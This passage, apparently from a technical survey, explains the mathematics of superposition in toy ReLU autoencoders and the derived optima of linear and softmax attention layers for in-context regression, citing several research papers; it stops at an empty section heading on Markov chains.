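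Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 ReLU autoencoders with 1,024 equally important features, 16 to 512 hidden dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. Here too, the capacities summed to approximately $m$ throughout, falling slightly short when the features were very sparse.

### Where capacity is not enough

Capacity describes the encoder and doesn't by itself determine how accurately the network reconstructs a feature. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves all the capacities unchanged but ruins the autoencoder's output. Accuracy also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues calculate how much of each feature's variance a decoder can recover from an antipodal pair of on/off features, each with capacity $1/2$. The best linear decoder recovers half, however sparse the features are, while a ReLU decoder recovers $1 - p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a feature is on. That is about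 99% when $p = 0.01$.

Scherlis and colleagues also found that all the sharing features form one large block in the quadratic model, whereas in the ReLU autoencoder with equal importances they often form many small blocks, such as antipodal pairs. A large block allows any division of capacity but ties the length of each vector to its capacity. Small blocks restrict the division, because the capacities in each must add up to a whole number, but the network can scale each block separately. They suggest that the ReLU autoencoder benefits from this separate scaling, while the quadratic model does not because its optimal lengths are already proportional to capacity. Small blocks also make the network easier to interpret, because a suitable rotation of the hidden layer leaves each neuron responding to only a few features, whereas with a large block each neuron responds to many.

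The small blocks also change how the ReLU autoencoder treats a very important feature. With six features in three dimensions, Scherlis and colleagues found that a feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. The two-feature case may explain this, since at $p = 0.01$ an antipodal pair has a lower loss than dropping the weaker feature until the stronger one is about 200 times as important. With six features in five dimensions, only two features have to share, and the important one keeps its own dimension.

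With many features, the ReLU autoencoder departs further from the quadratic solution. When the kurtosis is above 3 and all coefficients are equal, the quadratic model gives every feature the same capacity, $m/n$. But the narrow ReLU networks of *Emergent phases of superposition* drop some features even when all are equally important and equally frequent. When some features are more frequent than others, the frequent ones occupy more dimensions, as a capacity budget would suggest, but their vectors are slightly shorter. (Dimensions are measured here by the squared length after evening out the coverage, which is an upper bound on capacity.) In a shared block of the quadratic model, by contrast, a feature with more capacity always has a longer vector.

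## What geometry do the best solutions have when there are many features?

The capacity budget limits how many features can share a block of dimensions, but it does not determine the angles between their vectors. In the ReLU autoencoder, the best angles depend on the sign of each overlap as well as its size.

### Inputs with one active feature

Comparing a handful of candidates is impractical when there are hundreds of features. Elhage and colleagues instead split the expected loss by the number of features that are active:

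$$L = (1-p)^n L_0 + p(1-p)^{n-1}L_1 + p^2(1-p)^{n-2}L_2 + \dots$$

Here $L_k$ adds up the average losses for every possible set of $k$ active features. When nothing is active, the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$, so $L_0 = \sum_i I_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i)^2$, which is zero unless some bias is positive. If features are rare enough, most of the remaining loss comes from the next term:

$$L_1 = \sum_i I_i\int_0^1 \big(x - \mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2x + b_i)\big)^2dx + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\int_0^1 \mathrm{ReLU}\big((W_i\cdot W_j)\,x + b_j\big)^2dx.$$

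The first sum is the error in the active feature, and the second is interference at outputs that should be zero. With zero biases, a negative overlap $W_i\cdot W_j$ makes output $j$ negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, so there is no error. A positive overlap adds $(W_i\cdot W_j)^2/3$ to the loss when the features are equally important. A negative bias also removes the error from small positive overlaps, but it lowers output $j$ when feature $j$ is active.

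Suppose all importances are 1, the biases are zero, and every stored feature has a vector of length 1. For a fixed number of stored features the first sum is then constant, and only the angles are left to choose. The best angles minimize

$$\frac13\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2.$$

This resembles the Thomson problem of arranging electrons on a sphere so that their repulsion energy is as low as possible. The main difference is that features stop repelling each other once they are 90 degrees apart.

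A standard result in geometry is that at most $2m$ nonzero vectors in $m$ dimensions can have pairwise overlaps that are all zero or negative, and that only $m$ perpendicular antipodal pairs reach this number. A network can therefore store up to two features per dimension with no one-active interference. Storing more features requires some positive overlap.

### The shapes in a trained network

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with $n = 400$ equally important features and $m = 30$ hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity. They plotted $m$ divided by the sum of the squared vector lengths, which is roughly the number of dimensions per stored feature. As the features became rarer, this number stayed near 1 and then near $1/2$, rather than falling steadily. On the second plateau, the feature vectors are arranged in antipodal pairs, and the $2m$ limit may explain why this arrangement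 persists over a wide range of sparsity.

The capacities of individual features clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a shape:

| Shape | Dimensions | Features | Capacity of each | Sum of squared positive overlaps, per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 3 | 4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Triangle | 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Antipodal pair | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 5 | 2/5 | 0.19 |
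| Square antiprism | 3 | 8 | 3/8 | 0.26 |

(The last column is for vectors of length 1. There was also a cluster at 0, for features that the network dropped.)

In each shape in the table, the features are interchangeable, so they divide the dimensions equally. Some solutions of the Thomson problem are less symmetric and split into smaller shapes. For example, a triangular bipyramid has five corners in three dimensions. Three of its features form a triangle and have capacity $2/3$ each, while the other two form an antipodal pair perpendicular to the triangle and have capacity $1/2$ each. If all five shared the dimensions equally, each would have capacity $3/5$. Larger arrangements are therefore built from the shapes in the table.

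Eight features in three dimensions can sit at the corners of a cube or of a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees. Both shapes use the three dimensions fully, so each feature has capacity $3/8$ and its squared overlaps with the other seven sum to $8/3 - 1 = 5/3$. The twist keeps this total the same but shifts some of it from positive to negative overlaps. The positive part falls from $0.33$ to $0.26$, so the antiprism has a lower one-active loss.

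Capacity alone therefore doesn't identify a shape. The eigenvalues of $WW^\top$ don't either, since they are $8/3$ for both the cube and this antiprism when the vectors have length 1. Ivanov and colleagues add information about symmetry by sorting pairs of features into classes according to how the two features are related. Their classification covers all the shapes in the table.

The one-active term is relevant even in a network with 400 features, about 20 of which are active at once at $p = 0.05$, because a feature in a pentagon block receives interference only from the other four. At this activation probability, all four are inactive 81% of the time. Elhage and colleagues suggest that small blocks may be favorable for this reason. They also warn that the geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and may be partly peculiar to the toy network.

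### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon is the smallest shape in the table with positive interference, so the network must gain something else from it. Neighboring vectors are 72 degrees apart and overlap by $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.309$. The other two vectors are 144 degrees away, with an overlap of $-0.809$, which is free. With zero biases and vectors of length 1, the average cost of an input with one active feature is

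$$\frac{2 \times 0.309^2}{3} \approx 0.064.$$

The main alternative to the pentagon is to store four features as two perpendicular antipodal pairs and drop the fifth. The stored features then cause no error, while the dropped one gives a loss of $1/3$ when it is active, which happens on one input in five. The average loss is $1/15 \approx 0.067$, so the pentagon is only slightly better.

Elhage and colleagues varied the frequency of one of the five features while keeping the other four at $p = 0.05$. At first, the pentagon deformed smoothly. The other features moved away from the varied feature as it became more frequent and closer to it as it became rarer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two pairs and dropped the rare feature. They trained each network several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. They also plotted the losses of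 both geometries, and the two curves cross, so this is a first-order transition like the one for two features.

The near-tie shows why a switch should happen. Dropping a feature adds loss only when that feature is active, while the pentagon has some loss whichever feature is active. If the varied feature is active $f$ times as often as each of the others, the loss is $f/3$ for the pairs and $0.064\,(4+f)$ for a regular pentagon, in the same units. The two losses are equal at $f \approx 0.94$. The simplified weights therefore predict a switch in the right direction but far too early.

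Trained networks improve the pentagon by making its vectors longer and its biases negative. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derived a closed formula that shows how much this helps. They assume that exactly one feature is active on every input, which makes all the integrals elementary. For an output with squared vector length $\ell$ and a bias $b$ between $-\ell$ and 0, the contribution to the loss is $1/(3n)$ times

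$$(1-\ell)^2 - 3(1-\ell)b + 3b^2 + \frac{b^3}{\ell} + \frac{b^3}{\ell^2} + \sum_{j}\frac{(g_j+b)^3}{g_j},$$

where $g_j$ is the overlap with feature $j$ and the sum includes only other features with $g_j > -b$. The terms before the sum are the error in reading the feature itself. The sum is the interference that the bias fails to remove.

For the pentagon, the best length is 1.170 and the best bias is $-0.282$. The bias removes most of the interference from the two neighbors, and the extra length compensates for the lower readings. A feature at its maximum value of 1 gives a reading of $1.37 - 0.28 = 1.09$, but values below about 0.21 give a reading of zero. The average loss falls from 0.064 to 0.016, and the switch to pairs moves to $f \approx 0.2$, where the varied feature occurs about a fifth as often as the others.

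This overshoots the observed value because it ignores inputs with several active features. At $p = 0.05$, these make up about a tenth of the inputs with any active feature. When two of the four ordinary features are active, the expected error is about 0.25 for this pentagon and 0.11 for the pairs. If we include such inputs, the predicted switch happens when the fifth feature is roughly three times rarer than the others, reasonably close to the factor of 2.5 that Elhage and colleagues found.

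### Regular polygons as critical points

Chen and colleagues prove that, with two hidden dimensions, regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the one-active loss. Each polygon has its own best vector length and bias, and any remaining features have zero vectors. The square has length 1 and bias 0, so it is the same arrangement as two perpendicular antipodal pairs. They conjecture that for more than eight features, a polygon that uses all of them is a critical point only if the number of features is a multiple of four.

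With six features, the loss per input is 0.111 if the model drops two and stores the other four as a square, 0.069 if it drops one and stores the other five as a pentagon, and 0.048 if it stores all six as a hexagon. The pentagon's loss falls to 0.062 if the output for the dropped feature has a positive bias of $1/12$, the mean of that feature in these data. This improvement depends on the assumption that every input has one active feature. In the original data, most inputs have no active features when $p$ is small enough, and a positive bias causes an error on all of them.

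The hexagon also depends on this assumption. Its best bias is $-0.618$, so the network outputs zero for any feature value below about 0.35. Elhage and colleagues note that their networks do not arrange six independent features as a hexagon. Inputs with several active features probably explain the difference, as they did for the pentagon.

These results show that exactly regular shapes are critical points of the loss, so their regularity is not an accident of training. But a critical point need not be a minimum, and Chen and colleagues describe their classification as partial, so another arrangement could have a lower loss than the known polygons. The results also don't establish which polygon gradient descent or a Bayesian posterior favors.

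### Many overlapping features: the Persian rug

In a pentagon, each feature interferes with only a few others. In *The Persian Rug* (2024), Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger studied networks with up to 8,192 features, in which each feature overlaps slightly with many others. They kept the original model's data and equal feature importances but used separate encoder and decoder matrices. Their product, $M$, replaces $W^\top W$ and has rank at most $m$.

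As Cowsik and colleagues trained larger networks, the diagonal entries of $M$ became nearly equal to one another. So did the biases, which were negative. The off-diagonal entries looked like noise, with nearly the same total size in every row. In one network with 512 features and $p = 0.045$, the diagonal entries were $1.29 \pm 0.01$ and the biases $-0.18 \pm 0.01$. Exchanging two features would change individual entries of $M$ but hardly affect these statistics, a property they call statistical permutation symmetry.

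With this symmetry, every output has the same form:

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(a(x_i + \nu_i) + b\big).$$

Here $a$ is the common diagonal entry, $b$ the common bias, and $\nu_i$ the total interference from other features, divided by $a$. Because $\nu_i$ is a sum of many small independent contributions, it is approximately normally distributed. Its mean can be absorbed into $b$, which leaves only its standard deviation $\sigma$. The loss per feature is then

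$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a\nu + b)^2\big] + p\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u - \mathrm{ReLU}(a(u+\nu)+b))^2\big],$$

with $u$ uniform between 0 and 1. A minimization over whole matrices has become a minimization over three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $\sigma$.

The network can choose $a$ and $b$ freely, but the width of the hidden layer limits how small $\sigma$ can be. To see this, scale $M$ so that its diagonal entries are 1. Its eigenvalues then sum to $n$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared entries of $M$ sum to at least $n^2/m$. The diagonal accounts for $n$ of this, so the off-diagonal squares in an average row sum to at least $n/m - 1$. Multiplying by the variance of a feature gives

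$$\sigma^2 \ge \left(\frac p3 - \frac{p^2}{4}\right)\left(\frac nm - 1\right).$$

Equality requires $M$ to be symmetric with all its nonzero eigenvalues equal, which means the feature vectors form a tight frame. With ten features per dimension and $p = 0.01$, for example, $\sigma$ is at least 0.17, while an active feature has an average value of 0.5.

Cowsik and colleagues then built a matrix that reaches this bound without training. They started from a Hadamard matrix, a square array of $+1$s and $-1$s with perpendicular rows, selected $m$ of its rows, and multiplied the selection by its transpose. The result has intricate patterns resembling a Persian rug. After they chose the best $a$ and $b$ numerically, the matrix's loss was essentially the same as that of trained networks across a range of widths. The trained weights have none of these patterns, so the fine structure of the matrix makes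 little difference to the loss.

The three-number loss also shows how performance scales when features are rare. If $m/n$ is much smaller than $p$, interference overwhelms the signal and the loss per feature is about $p/3$, which is the loss from always outputting zero. If $m/n$ is much larger than $p$ but still small, the loss is of order $p^2n/m$, up to a factor of at most order $\log(1/p)$. No replacement for the ReLU that acts on each output separately can improve on $p^2n/m$ by more than a constant factor. Even a decoder given the list of active features would have to estimate their values from noisy readings.

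However, this analysis assumes normally distributed interference because it was observed in trained networks. It does not prove that the best weights have it, and at $m = n/2$ they don't. For small $p$, the bound gives $\sigma^2 \approx p/3$, so the loss per feature with normally distributed interference is at least about $p^2/3$, while antipodal pairs achieve $p^2/6$. Pairs have the same $\sigma$, but their interference comes from a single feature and is always negative. If large trained networks match the Persian rug at this width and sparsity, they are not at the global minimum. The symmetry also fails in the narrow networks of *Emergent phases of superposition*, which drop some of their features.

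### Recovering which features are active

The bound on $\sigma$ is closely related to an older one on the overlaps between vectors. In a set of $n$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps of a vector with the $n-1$ others sum to at least $n/m - 1$ on average. The largest overlap in absolute value, called the coherence $\mu$, must be at least the root-mean-square overlap:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}.$$

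This is the Welch bound, or Welch–Rankin bound. Sets of vectors that reach it are called equiangular tight frames, because every pair has the same overlap up to sign. The triangle reaches the bound with overlaps of $-1/2$, but the pentagon's largest overlap is 0.81 in absolute value, above its bound of 0.61. Coherence does not depend on the sign of the overlaps, so it does not reflect the pentagon's advantage when only one feature is active.

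*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* uses such frames to prove when a ReLU decoder can identify which features are active. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the decoder achieves "support recovery" if its nonzero outputs are exactly those of the active features.

In one theorem, features are active at random and their vectors form a tight frame with low coherence. The decoder then succeeds with high probability if the expected number of active features is well below $m/\log n$. The bias is close to $-1/2$ when the vectors sum to zero and few features are active. Readings are near 0 for inactive features and near 1 for active ones, so a threshold of $1/2$ separates them.

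A guarantee for every combination of $k$ active features is harder to achieve. An inactive feature must read as zero even when the $k$ features with the largest positive overlaps are active, and an active feature must stay above zero even when the other $k-1$ active features are those with the largest negative overlaps. A bias that meets both conditions exists exactly when, for every feature, the sum of its $k$ largest positive overlaps and its $k-1$ largest negative overlaps (in absolute value) is less than the squared length of its vector.

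For equiangular tight frames with $n > m+1$, the largest such $k$ is $\lfloor \lceil 1/\mu \rceil / 2 \rfloor$, which is of order $\sqrt m$, so the width has to grow roughly as the square of the number of active features. With 50 features in 25 dimensions, $\mu = 1/7$ and the guarantee covers any three active features. An example in the same paper recovers six, because most combinations are much easier than the worst one. More elaborate decoders can also do better. Shi and colleagues review results in which a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the hidden vector needs a width proportional to the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor.

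Arrangements can rank differently on support recovery than on squared error. In a triangle, any two active features can be recovered, because their outputs are each $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$ and the third output is zero. Two active features in an antipodal pair cancel, so both are lost. The triangle is therefore better for support recovery than a pair plus a dedicated dimension, although the latter had lower squared error for features with values between 0 and 1. This reversal is partly due to the data, since the triangle also has lower squared error when features are either 0 or 1 and $p$ is below $1/3$.

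The criteria also differ in how they treat the size of the outputs. An active feature whose output is 0.1 instead of 1 counts as recovered but contributes almost as much squared error as one whose output is zero. The second part of the theorem for random activity bounds the error in every value, but under a much stricter condition. For low-coherence tight frames, requiring every output to be within 0.1 of the correct value reduces the number of active features for which the guarantee holds by a factor of about 100.

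## For which tasks has the optimal attention layer been derived?

An attention layer is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a sequence. Unlike the toy autoencoder, which combines its inputs with the same weights every time, it computes new weights for each input. It multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. One position's score for another is the dot product of its query with the other's key. The softmax function turns a position's scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into positive weights $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$ that sum to 1, and the output at that position is the weighted average of the values. A layer can have several attention heads, each with its own matrices, and adds up their outputs.

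The expected loss of an attention layer is rarely a formula we can minimize, because the trained matrices multiply each other and their product is inside an exponential. Researchers have found the optimum for a few synthetic tasks and small layers, usually by simplifying the attention, restricting the weights or approximating the loss.

### Linear attention on linear regression

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In the toy version, the prompt contains $N$ examples. Each has an input $x_i$, now a vector of $d$ numbers, and a label $y_i = w\cdot x_i$. A query $x_q$ without a label follows, and the network should output $w\cdot x_q$. The coefficients $w$ are different in every prompt, so the network has to estimate them from the examples. The inputs and coefficients come from standard normal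 distributions.

Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the scores themselves as weights. Suppose the score of example $i$ is $x_i\cdot x_q$ and its value is $c\,y_i$. After division by $N$, the prediction is

$$\hat y = \frac{c}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

One step of gradient descent gives the same prediction. If a linear model's coefficients all start at zero, a step of size $c$ to reduce half the mean squared error on the examples changes them to $\frac cN\sum_i y_ix_i$.

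To find the best multiplier $c$, let $S = \frac1N\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$. The prediction is then $c\,w^\top S x_q$, and its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert(I - cS)w\rVert^2 = d - 2cd + c^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}(S^2).$$

The last trace is $\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)^2$. The $N$ terms with $i=j$ average $d(d+2)$ and the $N(N-1)$ others average $d$, which gives $d(N+d+1)/N$ in total. The loss is therefore

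$$d\left[1 - 2c + c^2\,\frac{N+d+1}{N}\right],$$

and its minimum is at

$$c = \frac{N}{N+d+1}.$$

With $d = 5$ and $N = 20$, the best multiplier is $20/26 \approx 0.77$. The remaining loss is $30/26 \approx 1.15$, or 23% of the loss from always predicting zero. A full step with $c = 1$ would leave 30%. The optimum is below 1 because the examples don't cover all directions evenly, and a smaller step reduces the error this causes.

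Even the optimal layer does much worse than ordinary least squares, which would make no error because twenty noiseless examples determine five coefficients exactly. Least squares requires inverting a matrix that depends on the examples, and a single layer of linear attention can't do that.

The calculation so far covers only one family of weights, but Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that no other weights give a lower loss. A general layer's prediction has the form $b^\top GAx_q$, where $b$ comes from the value weights, $A$ comes from the product of the key and query weights, and $G$ is the average of $z_iz_i^\top$ over the examples, with $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$. The loss splits into $d$ parts, one for each coordinate of the query. Part $j$ depends on the weights only through the matrix $ba_j^\top$,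 where $a_j$ is column $j$ of $A$.

The loss is not convex in $b$ and $A$, but each of its $d$ parts is convex in this matrix. Ahn and colleagues let the matrix take any value, including values that no $b$ and $a_j$ could produce, and found the minimum of each part. A single choice of $b$ and $A$ reaches all $d$ minima. The layer can't achieve a lower loss than it would if the matrix were unrestricted, so this choice is a global minimum.

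Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, added noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels and proved that every global minimum makes the same predictions as one gradient step. Their expression for the step size simplifies to a multiplier of $N/(N+d+1+\sigma^2)$, so the optimal step shrinks as the labels get noisier. They also showed that the loss equals a constant plus the squared distance between the layer's implied coefficients and those of ridge regression, the best possible estimate for these data. The optimal layer therefore approximates ridge regression as closely as the architecture allows.

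The labels can also come from a nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random weights. Mahankali and colleagues find that the optimum is still one gradient step for a *linear* model, as long as the distribution of functions is symmetric under rotation and meets some other mild conditions. They suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using more complex structure in the labels.

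If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the optimum uses a different step size for each direction. For directions with variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$, the step size that Ahn and colleagues derive is

$$\frac{1}{\frac{N+1}{N}\lambda_i + \frac1N\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

With 20 examples and inputs that have variance 4 along one direction and 1 along the other, the step sizes are about 0.22 and 0.77. On average the layer recovers 90% of the coefficient along the first direction and 77% along the second, so it underestimates the coefficient more where the inputs vary less.

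### The trained linear layer

Before the proofs appeared, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues had trained a single linear attention layer on this task (*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, 2022). Its weights approximately matched those of a hand-built layer that takes one gradient step. The trained layer also matched the gradient step on inputs outside the training range, where both quickly became less accurate. This is stronger evidence that the layer takes a gradient step than a low training loss would be, since two different algorithms could agree on the training distribution and differ elsewhere.

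Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that training can reach the optimum. They showed that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the expected loss converges to a global minimum with the same multiplier, provided the starting weights are small enough and have a special form. With these starting weights, the scores already don't depend on the labels and the values don't depend on the inputs, as at the optimum, so the proof doesn't explain how training would remove such dependence. They leave other random starting weights to future work.

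The loss fixes only the product of the value weights and the key-query weights, because multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. Their result also determines how that product is split. Gradient flow from their starting weights ends with the two matrices having the same norm. In the example with $d=5$ and $N=20$, the value weight is about 1.31 and each diagonal entry of the key-query matrix is about 0.59, which gives a product of 0.77.

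The layer keeps this multiplier even when a later prompt has more examples. As the number of examples grows, $S$ approaches the identity matrix and the best multiplier approaches 1, but a layer trained on 20-example prompts still shrinks every prediction by 23%. This leaves about 5% ($0.23^2$) of the original loss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on prompts of finite length permanently limits the layer's accuracy.

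Ahn and colleagues also studied layers with a ReLU in place of the softmax and networks with several linear layers, but had to restrict the weights:

| Attention | Restriction on the weights | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | None | Global minimum |
| One ReLU layer | Labels don't affect the scores | Global minimum under this restriction |
| Two linear layers | Labels don't affect the scores, inputs stay fixed between layers, and the key-query matrices are symmetric | Global minimum under these restrictions |
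| Any number of linear layers | Labels don't affect the scores, and inputs stay fixed between layers | Weights with a gradient as close to zero as desired |
| Any number of linear layers | Labels don't affect the scores, but inputs may change between layers | Weights with a gradient as close to zero as desired |

The ReLU layer gives zero weight to every example whose input points away from the query, which is about half of them. Its best multiplier is $2N/(N+2d+3)$, or 1.21 in the running example. The remaining loss is 39%, compared with 23% for linear attention, so the ReLU makes the layer worse at the task.

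For networks with three or more layers, the theory finds critical points or near-critical points, which need not be minima. Ahn and colleagues therefore trained three-layer networks with $d = 5$ and $N = 20$ on inputs with unequal variances. The loss fell almost to zero and the key-query weights approached the predicted form, which suggests that the critical point is a global minimum. But they kept the restrictions on the weights, so the experiment doesn't show what an unrestricted network would learn.

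### Softmax attention with one head

The softmax head in most transformers is harder to analyze. If its scores are $\omega\,x_i\cdot x_q$ and its values $\mu\,y_i$, its prediction is

$$\hat y = \mu\sum_i p_iy_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\omega x_i\cdot x_q}}{\sum_j e^{\omega x_j\cdot x_q}}.$$

The number $\omega$ controls how strongly the head favors examples that resemble the query. At $\omega = 0$ it averages all the labels equally, and when $\omega$ is large it copies the label of one or two examples.

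A rough calculation for large $N$ and $d$ gives the best value between these extremes. The weighted average of the inputs is close to $\omega x_q$, so the prediction is about $\mu\omega\,(w\cdot x_q)$, which is correct if $\mu\omega = 1$. But unequal weights make the average less reliable, as if the prompt had only $Ne^{-d\omega^2}$ examples. If the labels have variance 1, the resulting error is

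$$\frac{\mu^2e^{d\omega^2}}{N} = \frac{e^{d\omega^2}}{\omega^2N}.$$

This error is smallest at $\omega = 1/\sqrt d$, where it equals $e\,d/N$. The corresponding error for linear attention is about $d/N$, so a single softmax head needs roughly $e \approx 2.7$ times as many examples to be equally accurate.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, obtained the same $\omega$ as the limit of gradient flow on the expected loss. They assume that $N$ and $d$ are large and in a fixed ratio. The output multiplier converges to

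$$\mu = \frac{\sqrt d}{1 + e\,d\,\phi/N},$$

where $\phi$ is 1 plus the ratio of noise to signal in the labels. For a single head, they derived a lower bound on the loss and weights that attain it, and found that these match the limit of training. The optimality holds up to a constant factor, so it is weaker than the exact result for linear attention.

Their full model has several heads and several regression tasks, each with its own label and (after a rotation) its own coordinates of the input. Training has three phases. The loss first falls slowly while the gap between each task's strongest head and the others grows. It then drops suddenly as each head specializes in a single task, and finally the weights converge. With $H$ equally difficult tasks, using one head per task gives $1/H$ the error of the best single head. In the rough calculation, this factor arises because a head that serves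 one task can ignore the other tasks' coordinates, which replaces $d$ by $d/H$ in the error.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues prove that this arrangement is optimal only among weights they call equiangular, in which the heads have a certain symmetry, and they assume that all tasks have the same difficulty and size. They also start each head's keys and queries equal, and these remain equal during training, so $\omega$ can never become negative.

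### Two heads with opposite signs

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, found that ordinary training produces heads with negative $\omega$, which favor the examples that least resemble the query. They trained softmax layers from standard random weights with $d=5$, $N=40$ and a noise variance of 0.1, scaling the coefficients so that the noiseless labels had variance 1. With two heads, one always ended up with positive $\omega$ and $\mu$, and the other with negative values of nearly the same size.

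For small $\omega$, the attention weights of the two heads are approximately

$$p_i^{\pm} \approx \frac1N\big(1 \pm \omega\,(x_i - \bar x)\cdot x_q\big),$$

where $\bar x$ is the average input. Subtracting one head's output from the other's cancels the constant part and leaves

$$\hat y \approx \frac{2\mu\omega}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)\cdot x_q.$$

This is the gradient step of linear attention with multiplier $2\mu\omega$, except that it subtracts the average input. He et al. call it debiased gradient descent. Two softmax heads can therefore do what one linear head does, but a single softmax head can't.

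The calculation for one head also works for two. With $2\mu\omega = 1$, the error from having finitely many examples is about $\sinh(d\omega^2)/(\omega^2N)$. This falls steadily as $\omega$ shrinks and approaches $d/N$, the error of linear attention. The approximate loss therefore has no loss-optimal solution, only a limit that the weights can approach, because a smaller $\omega$ with a larger $\mu$ always gives a slightly lower error. He et al. also analyze an approximation to the loss and likewise find that $\omega$ tends to zero.

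The trained weights fit this picture well:

| | $\lvert\omega\rvert$ | $\lvert\mu\rvert$ | Overall multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head, trained | 0.52 | 1.42 | 0.74 |
| One head, formulas for large $N$ and $d$ | 0.45 | 1.63 | 0.73 |
| Two heads, trained | 0.13 | 3.5 | 0.91 |
| Two heads, in the limit | 0 | infinite | 0.88 |

(The last multiplier is the best one for a debiased gradient step on these data. The trained value of 0.91 is uncertain by a few hundredths because the two weights are rounded.)

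For one head, $\omega$ and $\mu$ each differ from the formula by around 15%, as one might expect with only five dimensions, but their product is almost exactly right. For two heads, $\omega$ is small but not zero. Training stops there because the approximate loss has hardly any slope left. At $\omega = 0.13$, the error from finitely many examples is only about 0.1% above its limit. He and colleagues report that $\omega$ first rises during training and then falls, while $\mu$ rises throughout.

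Adding more heads brings no further improvement. In a four-head layer, one head was positive, two shared the negative role, and the fourth had weights near zero. Such idle heads appear in only some runs, but the layer's predictions are the same either way. The optimum here therefore determines what the layer computes but not how many heads it uses.

He and colleagues also show that the two-head solution comes within a constant factor of the best possible estimator. That factor is not small in these experiments. Excluding the noise in the query's own label, the best gradient step has an expected squared error of about 0.14, while ordinary least squares has $0.1 \times 5/34 \approx 0.015$. The softmax layer has one practical advantage over linear attention. Its weights sum to 1 for any prompt length, so it can handle longer prompts than those in training, whereas a linear layer needs an explicit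 division by $N$.

A layer that has to solve several regression tasks would ideally have two heads per task, but it may not have that many. For layers with more tasks than heads, but fewer than twice as many, He and colleagues found that individual heads contribute to several tasks at once. They call this superposition, by analogy with features that share dimensions.

### Attention by position or by meaning

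The order of the examples does not matter in any of these regression tasks. In language, a word may attend to another because of that word's position or its meaning. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) constructs a task that a layer can partly solve using either position or meaning, and calculates which gives the lowest training loss.

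The inputs are sentences of a few words, each a random vector drawn independently from a normal distribution. A fixed "teacher" function produces the correct output by mixing the words of a sentence, partly according to their positions and partly according to their content. The "student", which has to imitate the teacher, is an attention layer. It adds a fixed vector to each word to mark its position, then attends using a single trainable matrix $Q$ for both queries and keys, which simplifies the equations. Two further assumptions are that $Q$ has only a few columns and that the values are the input vectors themselves, without a trainable matrix.

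Unlike the others in this section, the loss here is the error on a finite set of training sentences plus a penalty on large weights, not the expected loss over all possible sentences. Using a finite set makes it possible to vary the amount of training data, which the expected loss does not depend on.

To make the problem solvable, Cui and colleagues let the number of training sentences and the dimension $d$ of the word vectors grow to infinity at a fixed ratio $\alpha$, while keeping the sentence length and the number of columns of $Q$ fixed. In this limit, random differences between training sets average out, and a few summary numbers describe the trained matrix completely. One measures how well $Q$ aligns with the position vectors, and another how well it aligns with the teacher's weights. The summary numbers satisfy a closed set of equations, whose solutions give the training loss and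 test error at each minimum.

The loss has a positional minimum, where the student attends by position, and a semantic minimum, where it attends by content. The positional minimum is lower when data are scarce. The semantic minimum is lower once $\alpha$ passes a threshold, which depends on how much of the teacher's mixing is positional. The same kind of switch occurs between the two arrangements of a feature pair in the bias-free autoencoder, where both minima exist throughout and only their ranking changes.

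The amount of data plausibly matters because the student already has the position vectors and only needs to learn how to use them, but to attend by content it has to estimate the teacher's weights. These have $d$ unknown entries per column, so the number of sentences it needs grows in proportion to $d$. Cui and colleagues find that once the attention layer has enough data to attend by content, it does better than a linear model that can only use positions.

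The analysis covers the global minimum of a non-convex loss, which is more than most results on softmax attention achieve. But a sharp threshold exists only in the infinite limit, and although the theory determines which minimum is lower, it doesn't predict which one a training run will reach.

Much simpler tasks can also have several minima. Cui and colleagues give the example of a counting task that a small network can solve by different mechanisms, each at its own local minimum of the training loss. Suppose the network has to count how often the current symbol occurs in a sequence. It could attend mainly to copies of that symbol, because their share of the attention increases with their number. Or it could attend to all positions equally, which gives the frequencies of all the symbols at once, and leave the feed-forward layer after attention to pick out the right one. Both methods can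 give the correct count, so you can't tell from a low loss alone which one a network uses. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) studies how attention and feed-forward layers interact in such tasks.

### Predicting a Markov chain

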